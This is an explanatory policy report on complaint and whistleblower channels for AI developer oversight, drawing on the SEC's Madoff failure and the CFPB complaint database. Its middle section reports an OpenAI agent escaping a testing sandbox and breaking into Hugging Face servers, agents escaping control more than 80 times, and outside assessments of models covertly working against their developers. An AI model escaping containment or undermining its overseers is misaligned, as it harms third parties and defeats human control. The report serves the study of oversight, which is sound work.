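# Complaint, whistleblower and petition channels for the safety oversight of AI developers

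## What a complaints channel is and who oversees AI developers now

A complaints channel is a standing arrangement through which people outside a regulator can report harms, dangers or broken rules to a body with some power to deal with them. Regulators in finance, medicine, transport and nuclear power have run such channels for decades. Some reports have led to a safety review, in which a body with the necessary access and authority examines whether a product or a company's practices are safe enough. Since 2025 the European Union and the US states of California, Texas and New York have opened comparable channels for AI developers, mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Many people distrust these companies, but distrust alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. How much of it can become checkable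 claims depends on who may report, what they can see, and what the receiving body must do next.

### Complaints, tips, whistleblower reports and petitions

A complaint is a report by a user, customer or other outsider that a company has caused harm or broken a rule. For example, a diner who falls ill after a restaurant meal might write to the local food inspectors. A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge, usually a current or former worker, who reports wrongdoing or danger, such as a cook who tells the inspectors that the restaurant's manager relabels old meat. Unlike the diner, the cook risks retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or some other punishment for reporting.

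A tip is any report of suspected wrongdoing that reaches an enforcement body, from an insider or an outsider. A neighbour who phones the tax office about a shop with two sets of books has given a tip. So has a cook who reports an employer to inspectors, if the inspectors can bring a case. The categories overlap, and agencies do not all use the words the same way.

A petition is a formal request for a regulator to take a specific action, and the regulator must answer it under set rules. For example, parents might petition the town council for a crossing outside a school, under a by-law that requires the council to vote and give reasons. The parents do not have to show that anyone broke a rule, and the council may well refuse the request.

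### From report to result

All of these channels share six stages, which the diner's letter illustrates. The first is intake: the inspectors need an address or form for receiving complaints, and enough detail (which restaurant, day and dish) for somebody to check. Without intake, people go to a journalist or a lawyer, or give up, and twelve diners who fell ill from the same kitchen never find out about each other.

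Triage means sorting incoming reports to decide which ones staff examine first, pass on or close. Without it, staff handle reports in order of arrival or start with the most insistent complainants, and a report of a poisoning can wait for months behind minor complaints. Triage gets harder when publicity, lawsuits or a campaign increase the number of reports while the amount of harm stays the same, which is known as stimulated reporting.

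Then someone has to find out whether the complaint is true. An inspector enters the kitchen, takes samples and reads the refrigerator log. A body that cannot compel access has only the diner's and the restaurant's accounts, and can do little more than forward the complaint.

Action may mean an order, a fine, a closure or a new rule, and sometimes a reasoned decision to do nothing. A channel can gather excellent information and still fail to produce action because nobody has the power to do what the finding requires. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) considered this problem for adverse event reports in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. Adverse event reports describe harm that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. They thought existing authorities could address some of the risks uncovered by these reports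 without new AI-specific powers, and that a review of those authorities would show where the gaps lay.

The reply to the person who reported the problem is useful as well as polite. If inspectors tell a diner that they closed her file because she named the wrong branch, she can correct the mistake. Without a reply, she can't tell whether they investigated carefully or never opened her letter, and she may not bother to write next time.

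The last stage is publication, which lets people recognise their own case in someone else's and lets outsiders judge the inspectors. A published report can expose a whistleblower or a trade secret, so regulators have reason to publish less than they know. But if they publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a low number of fines means that businesses are following the rules or that inspectors are doing little.

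### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known explanation of why an overseer might wait for complaints instead of looking for problems itself comes from political science. The US Congress seemed to spend little effort checking on the federal agencies it had created, which other scholars had called neglect. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress was making a rational choice between two methods. In police-patrol oversight, Congress samples agency activity on its own initiative and searches it for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and object, and it steps in when somebody does.

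The second method takes the overseer less work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, ten of them with dangerous kitchens, and its inspectors can make 50 visits a year. If they choose restaurants at random, they will find one dangerous kitchen every two years on average. Now suppose diners complain about all ten dangerous kitchens and 40 harmless ones. The same 50 visits will find all ten, even though 40 of the complaints were mistaken, because the diners have used their own time and effort to do the searching.

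Complaints have a second advantage in the original argument. Legislators often write vague goals into law, so an inspector on patrol may not know what counts as a violation. A complaint identifies a particular person and their grievance.

If the danger were instead a contaminant without taste or smell that makes people ill ten years later, nobody would complain about the ten bad kitchens. The inspectors would spend their 50 visits on the 40 harmless restaurants and find nothing, while random patrols would still find half a bad kitchen on average. The saving from relying on complaints depends entirely on outsiders being able to notice the problem and connect it with its source.

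In the model in Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994), how much usable information legislators receive depends on how institutions are designed, including how hard it is for an outsider to sound the alarm. The paper argues against both the view that delegation is abdication and the assumption that oversight is sufficient.

The 1984 argument concerned government agencies. When an agency refuses a permit or publishes a rule, the people affected usually notice. Much of what matters for an AI model's safety happens inside a company before any customer uses the model, so the argument applies less well to AI developers.

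### What users of AI can and cannot see

Users can see what a model writes to them and what happens to them afterwards. At least eight US states have sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot, ChatGPT, hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A parent with a chat log can supply evidence for those claims, whether or not the courts accept them.

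Outsiders can also check a developer's visible conduct against its published documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a small example in its entries on Anthropic's web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Anthropic describes the crawler publicly, tells site owners how to block it and gives an address for reporting problems. Site owners can recognise the crawler's visits, so if a block failed, the owner would have everything needed to make a good complaint. Safety frameworks are more important. These are developers' published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, and anyone can read one and notice if a promised report never appeared.

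It is much harder to judge from outside whether a published report is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest in concluding that more auditing is needed. But one review supports the paper's point about public information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had material the public did not when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that it worked from a version with five passages missing from the public one, and that it also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more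 than two dozen questions.

Users can see almost nothing of how a company trains its models, how it uses them internally, what its unreleased models can do, or how well it secures them. An incident in the summer of 2026 involved most of these areas. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation would not have shown a user any of this, but Hugging Face, as the victim, and OpenAI's own staff could have raised an alarm.

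The state also says that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave that figure to the attorney general's office, and IBTimes UK notes that it reflects the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The public's rough idea of the scale of the problem therefore depends on what the developer chose, or felt obliged, to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues put whistleblower protection and outside evaluation alongside published disclosures because both can reveal what a company leaves out.

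### Who can examine a frontier developer's safety work

The EU AI Office has the broadest formal powers. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (in EU law, models that can do many kinds of task and be built into other products). According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains that the rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the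 Office can fine a company for refusing to supply information. For the year before August 2, 2026, the European Commission describes a softer arrangement of technical dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. The Office can now look for problems without waiting for a complaint, which in the 1984 terms is a patrol rather than an alarm.

The United States has no federal regulator dedicated to AI, though bills before Congress would create one. It relies on general law enforcers instead. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers most businesses, including AI companies. State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, enforce similar state laws and can issue subpoenas and sue. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according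 to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general sent a subpoena in October and sued on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws; no court has yet ruled. In both cases, the officials acted after OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

The remaining examiners are private organisations that developers have agreed to give access. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that such access usually rested on individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and that developers had considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. They also thought that no audit could yet rule out substantial deception by the company being audited. Two larger programmes have started since then.

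Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, since banks must accept examiners and Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. But the terms are strong for a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

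OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors". It presented the programme partly as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms for each assessor:

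| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
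| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These are serious investigations of things no user could see, but they fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The more important criticism seems to be thezvi's, that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a worried outsider would most want somebody to test.

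The two programmes also differ in how freely staff can talk. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For now, employees outside the approved group therefore cannot raise a safety concern with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

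## Tips to the US securities regulator, before and after Madoff

The assessors now working inside AI companies are there by invitation, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US stock markets and investment firms, can demand records and question people under oath. It still missed a multi-billion-dollar fraud by Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street broker, despite warnings that began in 1992. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with money from new ones and inventing the profits. He confessed in December 2008, when investors asked for more cash than he had. The most persistent warnings had come from Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst with no connection to Madoff's firm.

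### What Markopolos sent

In late 1999 Markopolos's employer asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could compete for the same clients. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told a House committee that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing sheet. Madoff claimed to hold 30 to 35 large-company shares and to trade options, contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. He supposedly sold some options for income and bought others as insurance against a falling market. Markopolos needed less than four hours to satisfy himself that this could not be true:

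- Madoff reported only 3 losing months out of 87. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had 28 in the same period.
- His returns had a 6 percent correlation with that index, meaning that the two hardly moved together. For a strategy built on large American shares, Markopolos would have expected 30 to 60 percent.
- With about 33 shares held in equal amounts, the collapse of one company would cost 3 percent of the basket. Madoff's worst month in seven years was a loss of 0.55 percent.
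- The options exchange's figures, printed in the newspaper, showed too few index options in existence for a fund of Madoff's size. This check took half an hour.

Markopolos could think of two explanations, both of them fraud. Either the returns were fictional, or Madoff was front-running, which means trading for himself just ahead of his brokerage customers' orders.

He took eight pages of this to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and met its head of enforcement, who he thought understood none of it. He sent a longer version in 2001 (in October by his recollection, in March according to the SEC's inspector general). The inspector general reported that Boston forwarded it to New York, where staff decided after one day not to investigate.

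A trip to Europe in 2002 helped him choose between his two explanations. He met 14 private banks and fund managers, and all of them boasted that Madoff would still take their money even though he had closed his fund to new investors. That suggested a Ponzi scheme, which needs new money to survive, because more money would dilute a front-runner's profits and make him easier to catch.

Markopolos sent the third version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", to the SEC's New York office in the autumn of 2005. It listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". A Boston branch chief had spent several hours at a whiteboard with Markopolos, found irregularities of his own and urged him to contact the New York office. The branch chief in New York never phoned Markopolos. In June 2007 he sent her documents for a new fund that lent people money to invest with Madoff. He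 took this as a sign that Madoff was running short of cash. In the spring of 2008 he e-mailed a 32-page version to the SEC's new director of risk assessment, heard nothing, and gave up.

All of the tipster's evidence was public. Madoff's claimed returns contradicted the exchange's trading figures, and anyone with the right training could work that out. The case is encouraging for outsiders in general, but perhaps less so for those worried about AI, because someone who doubts an AI developer's account of its own safety tests rarely has independent figures to compare it with.

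### Why the SEC missed it

Markopolos was understandably angry, and his testimony is harsh about individual officials, but the SEC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, confirmed his main points after searching about 3.7 million e-mails and interviewing 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) counted six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008, followed by three examinations and two investigations. He concluded that a competent examination would have uncovered the fraud.

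The basic test for a suspected Ponzi scheme is to ask somebody else whether the trades took place. SEC staff came close to doing this several times:

- In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities on behalf of brokers, but got them from Madoff instead of the company. Kotz thought that a direct request would very probably have exposed him sixteen years early.
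- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data. They never sent it, because the data would take too long to read.
- In the other, an assistant director asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades. It reported no activity in his account for the period. The assistant director did nothing about this, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
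- During the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took no further step.

Lack of expertise explains much of this. Kotz described the examination teams and enforcement staff as relatively inexperienced. Consultants who reviewed the examinations for a 2009 SEC audit found that examiners did not understand how Madoff executed and settled his supposed trades. They also noted that nobody had contacted his clients to check his story, although several were funds registered with the SEC.

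The staff's questions were also too narrow. Both examinations concentrated on front-running, and neither team seriously tried to analyse the impossible returns. The later investigation mostly considered whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He had to register in 2006, but the SEC's adviser unit did not then examine him.

Partly because of poor records, neither office knew that the other was conducting an almost identical examination at the same time. One team found out from Madoff, who mentioned that he had already given the other team what this one was asking for.

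The evidence that examiners deferred to Madoff because of his standing seems weaker than the evidence for the other failures. Examiners caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations, even implausible ones. Senator Charles Grassley saw "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", as The Washington Times (2009) reported. But Kotz found no improper connection that influenced the work and no interference by senior officials, and inexperienced staff might have believed a less famous man too.

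The failed examinations that followed complaints also helped Madoff raise money. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring.

### The system built afterwards

Kotz proposed that the SEC record who decided whether to act on each tip, and why. He also wanted people with relevant experience to review a tip before anyone closed it, and staff to interview the sources of credible complaints. The SEC later built a central database, the Tips, Complaints and Referrals system, so that a tip no longer stays in the files of the office that received it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up a programme to pay whistleblowers rewards. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower runs the programme.

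A report now moves through the system roughly as follows.

1. A person files it, usually through the electronic portal described in the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. The agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). About half were whistleblower tips, a term the SEC also uses for tips from outsiders.
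2. Staff decide whether to open an investigation, add the tip to an existing one or close it.
3. If a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their information helped can claim an award.
4. The SEC rules on the claims. Successful claimants in a case share between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects.

If a company pays a $5 million penalty in full, for example, its whistleblowers receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. They receive nothing from a $900,000 penalty or from one that goes unpaid. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower who had helped staff untangle complicated transactions won an award but got no money because the SEC had collected none. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that since 2020 the SEC has started from the full 30 percent when that amount is unlikely to exceed $5 million and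 nothing counts against the claimant. It reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay in reporting and four because the claimant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

The information must be original, which includes a person's "independent analysis" as well as inside knowledge. An outsider like Markopolos could therefore qualify today.

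Harry Markopolos left his reports to the SEC about Madoff unsigned because he feared for his safety. The Dodd-Frank Act lets people report anonymously and still claim an award, if a lawyer represents them and the SEC learns their identity before it pays. SEC staff can send follow-up questions through the lawyer without knowing the whistleblower's name. The act also forbids retaliation, and a whistleblower who suffers it can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

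Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, twice as many as the year before, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, an advisory by lawyers who include former SEC officials. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program FY24 Results* (2025) reports that J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million. In the same year, a letter to the SEC cited the rule in objecting to OpenAI's employee agreements. But whistleblower-rule cases were "notably absent" from the fiscal 2025 results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*.

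### Tips and awards in numbers

In the latest fiscal year with figures, which ended on September 30, 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* has comparable figures for earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Tips from the same two people | People given awards | Total awards | SEC enforcement actions |
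|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | 68 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | 48 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | 65 | $158 million | 348 |

Two people sent 56 percent of all whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024 and about 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Lawyers writing in Mondaq pointed out that without this pair, the apparent boom between 2022 and 2024 disappears, and the number of tips may even have fallen slightly. In fiscal 2025, tips from everyone else rose from just under 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third that is barely visible in the headline total.

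The ratio of the 65 award winners to the 26,000 tips, one to 400, is a poor measure of how many tips were useful. Awards are for information sent in earlier years, many tipsters never apply, and a tip that leads to a small penalty can't earn an award. Of the people whose claims the SEC decided in fiscal 2025, 48 won and 275 lost, so about one in seven succeeded.

### Whether paying for tips works

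In the SEC's own examples, tips worked as Congress intended. One person received about $2 million for alerting staff to an apparent ongoing investment fraud. A group shared about $12 million for leads that widened an investigation and added to the charges. But the SEC chose these cases because they went well, and it can't show what investigators would have found without the tips.

Experiments deal with that problem by comparing people who are offered a reward with people who are not. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) cites a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives. However, people in an experiment seldom risk their careers, and an increase in reports helps little if the extra reports are bad.

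Evidence on deterrence comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) cites two studies from 2020, by Leder-Luis and by Howard, as showing that these whistleblowers deter a great deal of fraud. I expect this to apply only partly to finance, because a government insurer has a record of every bill it pays, while a fraud like Madoff's consists of trades that never happened.

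More tips don't necessarily lead to more cases. Between fiscal 2023 and 2026 the number of tips rose by about 40 percent, while enforcement actions fell by 56 percent. The two repeat filers account for part of the rise, and the SEC's leaders say they chose to bring fewer cases to concentrate on serious violations. Some tips still get attention. The SEC (2026) says a new working group on fraud against ordinary investors, which reviews tips alongside other data, has led to more than a dozen new investigations.

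### Complaints about the programme

Whistleblowers' lawyers mostly complain that the SEC pays too few people and takes too long. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Amid Record Surge in Tips* (2023) reported that 68 people received awards in fiscal 2023, down from more than 100 in each of the previous two years. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from the advocates' outlet Whistleblower Network News, reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims in the first three months of fiscal 2026.

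Some of the waiting is unavoidable, because nobody can claim until a case has ended and the SEC can't pay until it has collected. The alarm about 2026 also proved premature. In February, Sean McKessy, who was the first head of the whistleblower office and now represents whistleblowers, saw "reason for cautious optimism" (Phillips & Cohen, *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025*, 2026). By then the SEC had made 82 preliminary award recommendations in a single year, and total awards more than doubled the next year. Smoak, writing for another whistleblower law firm, still finds the agency stingier than it used to be but sees strong support for the programme (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

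The SEC does not yet have a good way to deal with repeat filers. The lawyers in Mondaq accuse them of spamming the system and diverting staff from real fraud. The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But it can't use that power against someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award.

AI may add to the volume of tips. Whistleblower lawyers told Jarvis (2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*) that AI is producing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually become "compelling" cases. Experts have a similar worry about a new federal programme that pays for tips leading to criminal fraud charges, which could expose more fraudsters but also overwhelm the Justice Department with weak claims (Bantz, 2026, *Whistleblower 'Gold Rush' Might Strain DOJ, Experts Warn*).

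Anonymous filers must hire a lawyer, and these lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, so part of the money meant to attract informants goes to law firms. These firms also make much of the public case for bigger and faster awards. But a lawyer who earns nothing from a failed tip has a reason to reject weak ones and put strong ones in a form that SEC staff can use. Markopolos might have benefited from such help in 2000, although he told Congress that the SEC's problem was that it had too many lawyers.

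### What depends on a law and a fine

The awards depend on both. The money available for them also varies with enforcement. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, far less than in any of the four previous years, so there will probably be less to award to whistleblowers later.

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC even when there is no fine from which to pay a reward, but only if the communication concerns a possible violation of securities law. If an engineer believes that an AI model is dangerous but the company has not misled its investors, the SEC cannot reward the engineer's tip, and the rule may not protect it. If the company has told investors that the model is safe while knowing otherwise, the engineer may have a case.

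A regulator could copy the rest without any fines. A shared database, experienced reviewers, anonymous contact through a lawyer and routinely checking a company's claims with a third party would work as well for reports of danger as for reports of fraud. Protection from retaliation would too, once legislators had decided which concerns it should cover.

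## The US consumer finance complaint database and its rising volume

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) receives about as many complaints in three days as the SEC received tips, complaints and referrals in its record year. The Dodd-Frank Act created the CFPB to protect people who deal with banks, lenders, debt collectors and similar companies, and made responding to their complaints one of its main functions. Unlike Markopolos, the people who write to it need no special training, because they are reporting problems such as a wrong fee, a frozen account or a stranger's debt in their credit file.

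### How the CFPB handles a complaint

In 2025 a complaint went through these steps, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026):

1. The consumer fills in a form, which can cover up to four companies at once.
2. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, nearly always within a day. It refers a few complaints to other regulators and closes those that nobody can act on.
3. The company replies to the consumer and the CFPB within 15 calendar days. If it needs longer, it sends an interim explanation and has 60 days in all.
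4. The company picks a closure category: monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as a corrected credit report) or explanation only. It can also send the complaint back without a substantive answer, for example because it suspects fraud or an unauthorised third party.
5. The CFPB adds most complaints to a public database. Until August 2026 it also published the consumer's own account, known as the narrative, if the consumer agreed.
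6. Staff use the complaints to look for risks, assess companies and decide where to act.

The company therefore investigates itself, while CFPB staff monitor whether its replies are complete, accurate and on time but don't establish who is right. This arrangement is reasonable for a mistaken overdraft fee, which the bank can check in its own records and refund. It would work badly for a complaint that an AI developer's safety tests were unsound, since the developer would be judging its own tests.

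Companies met the deadline for 99.6 percent of complaints in 2025. They closed 53 percent with an explanation, 37 percent with non-monetary relief and less than 1 percent with money. By their own unverified figures, they paid about $105 million in total. More than half of that went to people who complained about checking or savings accounts, who sent under 2 percent of the complaints.

A consumer's chance of getting money also depends heavily on the company. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined about 177,000 complaints about bank accounts, of which 14.9 percent ended in a payment. The company's identity predicted its response better than the subject of the complaint did. Bank of America typically paid in 30 to 50 percent of cases, while Capital One's rate was generally below 15 percent and later fell below 5 percent. The banks may have received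 different kinds of complaint, but a gap that wide would give a regulator good reason to ask why their rates differ.

### What complaints have achieved

Many of the CFPB's enforcement cases started with complaints, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). This suggests that investigators read complaints, but doesn't show that they would have missed the cases without them.

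The best evidence that publishing complaints affected companies comes from bank deposits. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that banks under CFPB supervision lost uninsured deposits after consumers complained about them. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to worry about a bank's condition because their balances are too large for government deposit insurance to cover in full. Complaints about bank accounts led to larger deposit losses than other complaints did. The banks responded by offering higher interest rates. Publication evidently made complaints expensive for banks, but raising interest rates doesn't fix the problems customers complained about.

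Journalists have used the narratives too. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* describes how complaints helped its reporters find a lending business, owned by a Wisconsin tribe, that charged annual rates of 600 percent or more. One borrower wrote of owing over $11,000 on a $1,200 loan. The tribe's president defended the loans as legal. A few months after ProPublica's report, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general, denying the allegations but agreeing to stop lending in the state and forgive residents' outstanding loans. ProPublica doesn't claim its reporting caused the settlement.

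### Who complains

In 2025, Georgia had the most complaints per person and Vermont the fewest of any state. Georgians sent about 518,000 complaints, more than twenty times as many per person as Vermonters, who sent about 1,400. Worse treatment by financial companies is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Some of it may reflect local problems, and some may reflect who has heard of the CFPB or paid somebody to complain for them.

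The figures are a poor guide to which consumers don't complain. Only about one complaint in ten gives the consumer's age, and about 2 percent come from people who identify themselves as servicemembers, veterans or their families. The CFPB also counts complaints rather than people, so someone with one error on file at all three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which compile and sell people's borrowing records) may send a complaint about each bureau and a fourth about the lender that supplied the information.

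### How fast the volume grew

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent of the 2025 total. Complaints in all other categories also grew, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to 830,000 in 2025, but many of those also involved credit reports. For instance, the CFPB attributes most of the growth in debt collection complaints to people who found unfamiliar debts in their credit files.

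Published complaint totals for 2025 differ because they count different things. The CFPB sent companies 5.98 million of the 6.64 million complaints it received. In 5.42 million cases, the company confirmed that it had dealt with the consumer and closed the complaint with relief or an explanation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 5.4 million complaints sent to companies, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). The GAO probably used the public database, which omits complaints that companies return for reasons such as suspected fraud. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, also gives the widely repeated figure of a more than 4,200 percent increase, but this applies only to complaints about credit reports and similar consumer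 reports, which rose from 111,000 in 2018 to 4.8 million in 2025 by the GAO's count.

### Why it grew

The possible causes overlap. For example, a person with a real error in their credit file may pay a credit repair firm that uses an AI tool to fill in a template.

Consumer groups think the errors are the main problem. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) attributes the volume to deep faults in the credit reporting system. According to a June 2026 CFPB statement, the three credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This supports the groups' view, since many people got something changed, but relief is weak evidence of error. Companies defined relief differently, and the law requires a credit bureau to block an entry within four business days of receiving an identity theft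 report, before anyone has established that a theft occurred. Errors must also have been common in 2019, when the CFPB received about one-fortieth as many credit reporting complaints, so they explain the high volume better than its doubling twice in two years.

Credit repair firms charge people to get negative entries removed from their credit reports, including accurate ones. The CFPB says that some of these firms charge for submitting complaints and hide their involvement. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, but a single credit bureau made more than 90 percent of those returns, which weakens the total as evidence for the CFPB's claim. Either that bureau detects fraud far better than its competitors or it uses the label more freely, and it has an interest in having fewer complaints to answer.

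There is better evidence that many people are sending the same letters. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared all 3.8 million published narratives with one another. McKenna, a fraud commentator, prepared the analysis with an AI model, Claude Fable 5. Overall, 43 percent of narratives, and 59 percent of those from 2025, exactly match at least one other. That overstates the problem a little, because one person who sends the same text to three credit bureaus creates three matching complaints. Under a stricter test, which counts only families of near-identical letters that came from at least three states on at least three dates, shared letters made up 39 percent of the narratives long enough to compare, and 54 percent in 2025.

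A complaint that copies a template can still be true. Two of the templates are the Federal Trade Commission's own sample dispute letter with the word "dispute" changed to "delete". The analysis covers only the 22 percent of complaints with a published narrative. McKenna argues that templates work, since 46 percent of the complaints in these letter families won non-monetary relief, against 21 percent of all others. Much of that gap probably exists because nine in ten of the template complaints concern the three credit bureaus, and credit reporting complaints of every kind often end in non-monetary relief (40 percent did in 2025).

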